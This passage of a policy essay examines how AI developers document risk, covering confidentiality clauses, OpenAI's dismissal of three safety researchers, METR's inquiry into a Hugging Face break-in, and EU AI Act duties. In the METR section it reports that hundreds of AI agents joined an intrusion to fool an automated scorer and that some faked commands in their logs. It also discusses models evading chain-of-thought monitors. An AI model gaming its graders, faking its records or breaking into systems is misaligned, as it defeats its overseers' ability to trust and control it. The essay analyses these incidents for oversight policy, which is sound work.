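English law may give that promise some force. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a court can stop a company from enforcing a contract term if it clearly promised not to and somebody relied on that. A former engineer who criticised Google after hearing the executive's assurance could try this defence. But she would have to pay a lawyer and show that the executive had made a promise about the future, not just described current practice. A company can also often withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice.

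British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, whatever the contract says, but not all public criticism. Removing the clause would spare staff from working out which of their statements are protected. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". A more innocent explanation may be that companies copy standard terms into contracts for years without thinking about them, but this is less convincing once staff have complained and the company has changed the terms for new recruits. Google could release everyone from the clause with a short written notice, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff in 2024.

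### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to classify, because the company says they mishandled information and the researchers say they were doing their jobs. On 8 October, about a week after losing their jobs, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni posted online a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies giving their side. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

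*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes three different situations. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He later said that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

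Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful, and the companies want to avoid designs that would make this text unreadable or misleading. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

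Wang's case, according to the letter, was about a sensitive email she opened by mistake, not about talking to outsiders. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so, and the executive's messages stayed mixed in with her own. She told the executive within minutes of opening the sensitive one.

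OpenAI disputed the researchers' version, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what any of the three had done. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

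The clearest conflict is over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the letter describes rules that were still changing during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general policy on sensitive information but no specific one on how much to tell an outside investigator. The policies in force on the dates of Korbak's messages, and any instructions his managers gave him, would do much to settle this.

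Outsiders don't know what information the company thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs. The three say they were not the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. If one of them sues, discovery could produce the messages and policies. But if lawyers ran the investigation, privilege could protect much of what it found.

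OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals because of privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, so its silence is not evidence that it has no case. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well. Their account of Wang's case is the most detailed, and if it is complete, dismissal looks harsh. It is also the one OpenAI could most easily contradict with access logs and emails.

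Other evidence suggests that OpenAI does not punish all public speech about risk. The letter notes that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public petition about slowing the automation of AI development, and that Wang had coined the term "pacing". The company evidently did not dismiss hundreds of people for signing. But signing a petition is safer than Korbak's work in one respect, because it requires no confidential information. An investigator like METR needs to learn things the public does not know, so the employee who deals with it is always close to the limits of what he may disclose.

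The researchers argue in their letter that the dismissals will frighten other staff whether or not the three are innocent. If conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could address much of this concern without discussing individuals by publishing its rules for contact with outside safety organisations, as the researchers ask.

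### Weighing warnings against secrecy

It is hard to measure how many warnings these limits prevent, because people who are silenced entirely leave no trace. Liguori spoke despite her clause, as did the two employees who talked anonymously to the Post. The warnings of September 2026 show that many researchers were willing to speak, but not how many others stayed quiet.

A clause can discourage people from speaking even if the company almost never enforces it. Suppose a former engineer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her old employer will sue her if she speaks out, and that defending herself would cost £150,000. Her expected cost is only £3,000, but a lawsuit could ruin her and a warning would earn her nothing. She may therefore stay silent about a danger even if her warning would be worth far more than £3,000 to the public.

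Companies still have to keep some information confidential, including dangerous material such as the ten answers in the biology case, any description of how users got past the model's refusals, users' conversations, and details of unfixed security flaws. A confidentiality duty already covers all of this, so none of it justifies a ban on criticism. If a former employee says something false and damaging, the company can usually sue for defamation without a special clause.

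The best defence of a non-disparagement clause is that a company may be unable to answer a critic without revealing secrets. A former employee might truthfully say that managers rejected her safety proposal, but leave out that they adopted a better one. This puts the company at a real disadvantage, but a lifetime ban is a drastic remedy. A mutual non-disparagement promise is easier to defend in a dispute settlement, where each side gives something up and usually has a lawyer.

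Trust between colleagues is a stronger argument for confidentiality, and it also affects what companies write down. An engineer who thinks a colleague might post her email will be less willing to write that a launch should wait. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. If leaks became routine, more discussion of risk would probably move to phone calls, and regulators and courts would have less to read.

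Strict confidentiality makes public warnings vaguer. Coxon and Hubinger gave estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which they could do without disclosing a test result. In their letter, the three OpenAI researchers support their concern about monitoring by quoting a colleague's public statement that it is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", but they give no internal measurements. The public can therefore learn that experts are afraid, but much less about which model failed which test and what managers did next.

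If companies removed every non-disparagement clause, a biology researcher could say in public that her former employer was careless, and the company could reply that she was mistaken. She still could not reveal that two engineers had asked for a delay, or show anyone the memo in which managers refused it.

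## What a duty to document must specify

A law could make the company write that memo, keep it and show it to a regulator. Whether the memo then mentioned the two engineers' objection would depend on how lawmakers drafted the duty. Any documentation duty has to settle five things:

1. Content: what the developer must write down, and what event obliges it to start writing.
2. Retention: how long it must keep the record.
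3. Access: who may read the record, and whether they have to ask for it.
4. Accuracy: what makes a record false or misleading.
5. Penalty: what follows if the developer breaks one of these rules.

If lawmakers leave one of them out, a warning can disappear even though the company obeys the law.

### The biology case under each rule

A law that requires a developer to record only its test results would cover the questions, the answers and the failure rate, but not a researcher's view that the launch should wait. To capture that view, the law must also require a record of who approved the release, what they knew about the failures, and who objected and why. The duty should begin when a test starts, because if it begins only when the test is complete, a manager can stop a 200-question test after 50 questions and record nothing.

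Without a retention rule, a company's chat system can erase a written warning about a model after 60 days, long before anyone misuses the model and a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. Lawmakers could start the retention period when the company withdraws the model, since a model may stay in use for years.

The duty must also give someone outside the company access to the file, because otherwise even a complete file can't warn them. Letting a regulator request documents by name helps little, since it may not know that the biology test took place. The developer could instead send the regulator a summary of every such file and provide the rest on request. The access rule also has to address legal privilege, or the company will ask its lawyers to write the memo so that it can be withheld. The law could require the manager who approved the release to write the memo as an ordinary business record, while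 any separate legal advice stayed privileged.

A ban on false statements would allow a record to say "refusals held up across most prompts" about a model that refused 190 of 200 questions, because the sentence is true. A stricter accuracy rule would treat a record as misleading if its author left out something they knew that would change a reader's view of the danger. The rule should judge authors by what they knew when they wrote, so a researcher who honestly reported a 5 per cent failure rate has done nothing wrong if the true rate later turns out to be 9 per cent.

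The penalty must outweigh what a company gains by not keeping a record, for the reasons in the earlier worked example, but it need not be a fine. A regulator could delay the release until the file is complete. A court could let jurors presume that a missing record was unfavourable to the company, which would directly help an injured person. Federal courts now require proof of intent before allowing that presumption for lost electronic records, so lawmakers would have to remove that requirement.

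### Process regulation and the 15 goals

None of these rules forbids the company to release the model. Casper and colleagues compare process regulation of this kind to nutrition labels on food, and call a ban on an ingredient substantive regulation. Weak evidence of harm can be a reason to delay a ban, since a mistaken ban does damage, but it is a poor reason to delay a labelling rule, because the label supplies some of the missing evidence.

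The first of their 15 goals is a government institute that studies AI risks. Nine more concern documents. Developers would register their frontier systems and describe each system's size and intended behaviour. They would report on their own risk assessments, assessments by independent parties, their plans to reduce risk and what happens after release. They would also document security, computing power and procedures for shutting a system down. Two more goals would give outsiders access to these documents and allow developers to be compared in court, so that the paperwork does not become a formality. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

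The list is strong on the content and access parts of the five-part test and weak on the rest. No goal sets a retention period or defines a misleading record, and none expressly covers who objected to a release, so a developer could meet all 15 and still leave the two engineers out of its records.

Casper and colleagues also checked how many of the goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025. The counts below come from their table.

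| Jurisdiction | Enacted or existing | Partly enacted | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The table is nearly two years old, and several governments have legislated since. It also records only whether a rule existed, which is little evidence of how well anyone enforced it. But the table shows that none of the seven had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

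That power would matter in the biology case. Suppose two rival developers had found similar failure rates and had each paid biologists to check the answers before release. A plaintiff who could show this could much more easily argue that the defendant was careless. American courts already accept evidence of what is usual in an industry, but a plaintiff has trouble getting it when it is in competitors' confidential files. Comparison helps less if every developer is careless, but a court can still find one of them at fault. In the 1932 tugboat case, the court faulted the owner even though few boats carried a radio.

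### What METR saw at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn from a developer's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

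OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised inside a software repository. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work so that they could fool it. This finding about motive depended on the reasoning in the transcripts, which a list of the agents' actions would not have included.

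The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts from a plain search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then looked for the agents that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they now had the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The extra transcripts changed their account considerably. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was part of the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

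The investigators could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope left out how well the company's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident and how it planned to prevent another. It also left out earlier episodes, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Finding out which managers saw those signs, and what they decided, would require records of deliberation that were outside METR's remit. The Decoder reports that METR had argued for a broader inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or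 months.

Logs can be lost or inaccurate. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository while closing a security hole, which by its own account erased the messages on an earlier board. There is no sign that it meant to hide anything, and engineers handling a security incident may not think to preserve logs. A retention rule could still require them to copy the logs first. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they show that a log can be false without any employee lying, so a duty to keep logs should specify how the developer verifies them.

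METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and the investigators could say whether those cuts mattered. They said that, apart from the cuts they flagged, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The terms had been tighter in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve an entire post about a different evaluation, as METR (2026) disclosed in that post. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that some judgement calls in the drafting were affected by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have to consider this, because they would not need an invitation.

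### Promises of lasting access

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company said outside groups could assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI's published principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

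The terms became clearer in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people for four months, and a similar right to explain the limits of the work.

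In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and even Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary pilots but finds they fall short of Altman's promise.

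The assessors' lack of access to Slack is probably the most serious gap. They can examine a model and many of the company's tests of it, but they would not see a message such as "5% failure, I think we should hold the launch." OpenAI has an understandable reason to refuse access, since the same channels carry trade secrets and gossip about colleagues. A documentation duty could address this by requiring a separate record of each release decision, which assessors could read without seeing the company's other messages.

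### Risks that arise before release

Many documentation rules apply from a model's release, but a developer's own staff use its newest models before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a duty that began at release would not have required any record of it.

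In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe what could go wrong with a model inside a company, even if no customers use it. A model that helps with AI research could distort safety results, plant security holes in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Outsiders could steal the model, and insiders could misuse it.

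They propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. An auditor could check the answers to some of their questions, such as how long a model usually runs without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training system an expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors. Specific questions leave less room for bland answers than a general request to "describe risks".

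Maheshwari and colleagues would require a developer to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. In the biology case, this would move the record earlier. If the researcher's colleagues had used the model for six weeks before her test, the developer would have had to state at the start of that period that nobody had yet checked the model's refusals.

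### Cost, and the slope towards heavier rules

Developers can fairly object that good documentation takes skilled people away from other work. Charnock and colleagues accept that demanding tests are expensive to run reliably. They suggest that developers report scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and note that companies already publish such scores for new releases. The burden would be heavier for a small company, which is one reason to apply the duty only above a certain level of computing power or spending. Such thresholds are crude, but Casper and colleagues argue that mistakes do little harm under process regulation because a company wrongly covered only has to fill in some extra forms. That argument is convincing for registration but weaker for a full risk assessment, which is much more expensive than filling in a form.

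Casper and colleagues respond to the fear of stricter rules and more lawsuits by arguing that only persuasive evidence would bring them about. This does not fully address one of their own goals, which is to let courts compare different developers' documents. Such comparison would increase liability without any further vote by lawmakers, because each careful developer would in effect raise the standard for the others. A legislature that wanted to reassure companies could adopt the reporting duties first and leave comparison for later, but it would then lose one of the two safeguards against empty paperwork.

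### Box-ticking and secrets

A company can produce empty paperwork, such as a hundred pages on its "robust governance" that never mention ten dangerous answers found in testing. Comparison in court is one remedy. METR's use of random messages suggests another, in which an inspector picks a few entries at random from the raw test logs and checks whether the official file mentions them. The developer can't know in advance which entries the inspector will pick. This works for findings, which are logged, but it won't reveal an objection that was only spoken.

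To protect secrets, Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and reserve details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Some information could also be released after a delay. The private version of METR's report, for example, quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. Readers lost some of the evidence but could still follow the argument. Redaction helps less when a company mainly fears embarrassment because, as Charnock and colleagues admit, a regulator may still dislike what it reads. Regulators can also leak information or be hacked, so the ten biology answers themselves should be kept in as few places as possible.

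### Keeping frank talk on the record

The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to keep records will lead people to discuss risks honestly only by phone, leaving no written record. Aviation and medicine have tried to solve this problem by protecting people who speak frankly.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. That failure led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional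 violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which licenses them.

The regulator gives up some punishments and learns about dangers it would otherwise never hear of, but the public doesn't learn the names. The reports supplement compulsory records, such as those from the flight recorders that airliners must carry whether or not anyone admits a mistake.

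AI developers could report near misses to a neutral body in the same way, but two features of aviation would be hard to copy. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so an anonymous report is useful to all of them without identifying any one airline. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess whose model had failed a biology test. Aviation regulators also forgive unintentional errors, but a manager who releases a model after reading about a 5 per cent failure rate has acted deliberately.

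The self-critical analysis privilege would instead let companies withhold candid reviews of their own failings from an opponent in court. It dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings about his death. The judge thought doctors would stop criticising each other's work if the minutes could be used in a malpractice suit. Almost every US state now protects medical peer review by statute.

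Courts have been reluctant to extend the privilege beyond medicine. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to create a similar one for universities' reviews of their professors. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The appeal court ordered the company to produce them, without deciding whether the privilege existed. It reasoned that companies would keep holding routine safety reviews because they have many other reasons to do so, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

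This privilege weakens an injured person's case. In the biology case, a plaintiff would learn that the refusals failed but lose the discussion that shows who knew and went ahead, which is the most important evidence for punitive damages. The public may not benefit either, because the privilege does not require the company to tell a regulator or another developer what it learned, whereas NASA does pass such lessons on.

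Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by treating discussion before and after an incident differently. A developer's review of what went wrong could be shielded from plaintiffs if the company promptly sent it to a regulator. The record of the decision to release the model would stay open to discovery. *Dowling* supports this distinction, because a developer has to test a model and decide whether to release it regardless of the disclosure rules, while a thorough review after an accident is easier to skip.

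Managers could still make the decision by telephone and write an uninformative memo afterwards. To make that harder, the duty could let anyone who took part in the decision add a short statement that managers may answer but not edit. The two engineers could then record their objection whether or not the memo mentioned it.

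## Documentation rules in the European Union

In the European Union, the developer in the biology case would already have to record its test results. If it had signed the EU's voluntary code, it would also have to send a regulator its reasons for releasing the model. Both requirements come from the AI Act of 2024, which sets separate documentation duties for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and for the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the duties for sensitive uses but leaving those for general-purpose models unchanged.

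### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The file must explain the main design choices and include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The signatures make it harder for a company to claim later that no identifiable person saw a result. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms.

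The system must also be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Article 19 requires those logs to be kept for at least six months, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* gives a period of ten years after the system goes on the market for keeping the technical documentation and the provider's quality-management documents.

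The difference could matter to an applicant who is rejected by a hiring system in January and complains in October. The provider must still have the file on how it tested the system, but it may have deleted the log of how the system handled her application. She could argue that six months was too short, because the Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose. The ten-year period for keeping the file runs from the system's launch, so it could end while employers are still using the system.

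These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system already on the market by the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the file, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

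### General-purpose models

The biology model can do many kinds of task, so the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, apply to it. *Article 53*, published on the European Commission's website, requires a developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation. The developer must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

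An annex lists the minimum contents of the documentation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page notes that the detail should suit the model's size and risk. Every developer must describe the model, its training data and the computing power used. A developer whose model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, must also include its evaluation results and describe its adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

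The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the extra duties that Article 55 places on developers of such models. The developer must evaluate the model, document its adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft. It must also document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

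The Act is less specific about how long general-purpose developers must keep their files. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model's launch. Article 53 sets no period for the developer itself and does not mention earlier versions of the file. A developer that retrained the biology model could perhaps update the file by replacing the 5 per cent failure rate with a better figure.

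The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These duties may therefore not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains in detail how developers can comply with them. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

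Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, according to METR, though xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Commission guidelines that suggest a "gap analysis" comparing the company's own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta must therefore still document its compliance, but has more freedom to decide what it says about a release.

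A signatory first writes a safety framework and shares it with the AI Office. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces risks, who is responsible, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In the biology case, the framework might allow refusals to fail at most 2 per cent of the time. If managers released a model whose refusals failed 5 per cent of the time in testing, they would have to explain why. A framework that required only "robust refusals" would be much easier to satisfy.

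The second document is the model report, which the company sends to the AI Office before it puts the model on the EU market. It describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the part that outside evaluators played. Measure 7.2 of the chapter also requires the company to give:

1. a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable
2. the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
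3. an account of how it decided to go ahead

The account must state whether people outside the company influenced the decision. It does not have to state whether anyone inside opposed it.

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep descriptions of their safeguards and evaluations, including evaluation results, for at least ten years after the model's launch. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so they can show the AI Office how they followed the chapter. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Code's Transparency chapter sets the same ten-year period for the general technical documentation.

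Incident records have shorter deadlines and a shorter life. METR lists how soon a signatory must report each kind of incident:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

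After a serious incident, the company must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and keep its incident documentation for at least five years. If the biology model helped someone make several people ill, an honest analysis would probably have to mention the earlier test. But a test that produces ten dangerous answers and harms nobody is not a serious incident, so whether the company must record it depends on the duties to document testing.

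### What the Commission can demand

Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the Commission's power to request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information" it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Because it can request information as well as documents, it can ask about things that nobody at the company wrote down. The company remains responsible for an incomplete or misleading answer even if a lawyer answers on its behalf.

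The AI Office can test a model when documents are not enough or, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the source code. In the biology case, the experts could put the same 200 questions to the model and estimate the failure rate even if the company had deleted its own results, but they could not learn from testing what the managers had said about the first result.

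A developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refused requests and misleading answers among the grounds for a fine. The EU's maximum exceeds the $60 million fine in the earlier worked example for companies with a turnover above about $2 billion, although the Commission could impose much less.

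The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office stronger powers over most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The AI Office may also order the company to keep any documents needed to check compliance. Such an order resembles a litigation hold, but it comes from a regulator and does not require a foreseeable lawsuit.

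The duty to assess biological risk applies to the model rather than the chatbot built on it, and Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not expressly grant the power to search offices or order companies to keep records. It is unclear whether the AI Office could use an inspection of the chatbot to obtain records about the model's release.

Neither article mentions legal privilege. In competition investigations, the EU's Court of Justice protects advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but it held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not protected. If the court applied the same rule to the AI Act, a researcher could not keep her warning from the Commission by addressing it to in-house lawyers. An American developer would then have less protection in an EU investigation than in a US court.

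### The biology case in Europe

The answers below assume that the developer has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in the EU.

| Record | Must the developer write it down? | Would the AI Office see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dangerous answers to 200 questions | Yes, under both the Act and the Code | Yes, in the model report |
| The two engineers' objection | No express duty | Only if it asked, or if someone told it |
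| The decision to release | Yes, under the Code | Yes, with reasons, in the model report |

The test result is the clearest of the three. The Code requires the model report to include all evaluation results relevant to a systemic risk, and biological weapons are among the risks it names. But the developer could argue that one researcher's informal test was not part of its official evaluation. A manager also stopped the test after 50 questions, so it is uncertain whether it has a "result".

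To guard against selective reporting, the Code requires at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to reliably reveal occasional dangerous answers. If 10 of 200 answers are dangerous, there is about a 77 per cent chance that the sample will include none of them.

The engineers' objection is much easier to leave out. The Code commits signatories to letting staff challenge risk decisions, but does not require anyone to record the challenge. The Act requires even less. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the Act does not prescribe "any particular internal governance" within a company. A model report could omit the objection and still truthfully say that the head of the release team weighed the evidence and approved the launch.

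The AI Office could ask whether anyone involved in the testing had advised against release, and the developer would have to answer completely or risk a fine. But officials would need a reason to ask, and by the time they had one, the company's chat system might have deleted any messages containing that advice. One of the engineers could alert them through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

The Code adds most to the Act in its rules on the decision to release a model. Article 55 requires a developer to assess and reduce the risks, but not to explain why it released the model. A signatory must give its reasons in writing before the launch, when it cannot yet know whether anyone will be harmed. Because the company writes this justification for its regulator, it will probably express more confidence there than in the discussion that preceded it. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could show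 compliance in another way and might never write such an account.

Whether a developer can be fined for a misleading statement depends partly on how the AI Office obtains it. A developer that wrote "refusals held up across most prompts" in answer to a formal request could face a fine for a misleading or incomplete answer, even though the sentence is true. The same sentence in a model report under the Code is harder to punish, because the Code is not law. The Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, or formally request the information under Article 91.

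The public would see much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary of its model report only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may redact the summary. But a plaintiff in the United States could request the full report from the developer during discovery. The developer would have difficulty claiming attorney-client privilege over a document it wrote for a regulator and sent to one. European rules could therefore give American courts a record that American lawyers would have advised the company not to write.

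### Early enforcement and complaints about the burden

The Commission's use of its new powers is hard to follow from outside. Article 91 does not require it to announce a request for documents, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what it receives, so the AI Office could question a developer for months without the public knowing. However, the AI Office must publish its decisions, including any fine, when it finds that a chatbot or another system under its supervision breaks the rules.

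Companies objected to the Code before enforcement began. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its executive Kent Walker warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

Kaplan's complaint has some basis when it comes to release decisions, since Article 55 does not expressly require developers to describe how they made them. But a regulator can hardly judge whether a company has reduced a risk enough without knowing why the company thought it had. Walker's concern about secrets is a better argument for protecting the reports than for not writing them. The AI Office will hold detailed accounts of the most advanced models from several rival companies, which makes it an attractive target for hackers.

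The Code can also slow a launch, because it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) with a model before release. Testing can run alongside other work, and a signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. A company rushing to release a more capable model does not get this exemption, but such models also need testing the most.

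Lawmakers partly accepted the argument that the rules were too burdensome, but only for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council say in the amendment that compliance had become "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. That is a fair reason for a delay, since a company cannot easily document that it meets an unfinished standard. They also say that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That claim is hard to reconcile with the exemption for systems already on the market, because a provider that launches before the new deadline may never have to write the required documentation.

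## Documentation rules and bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on how frontier developers must document risk, so the American rules come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws require less than the EU does, and less than California's legislature tried to require in 2024.

### California's vetoed bill

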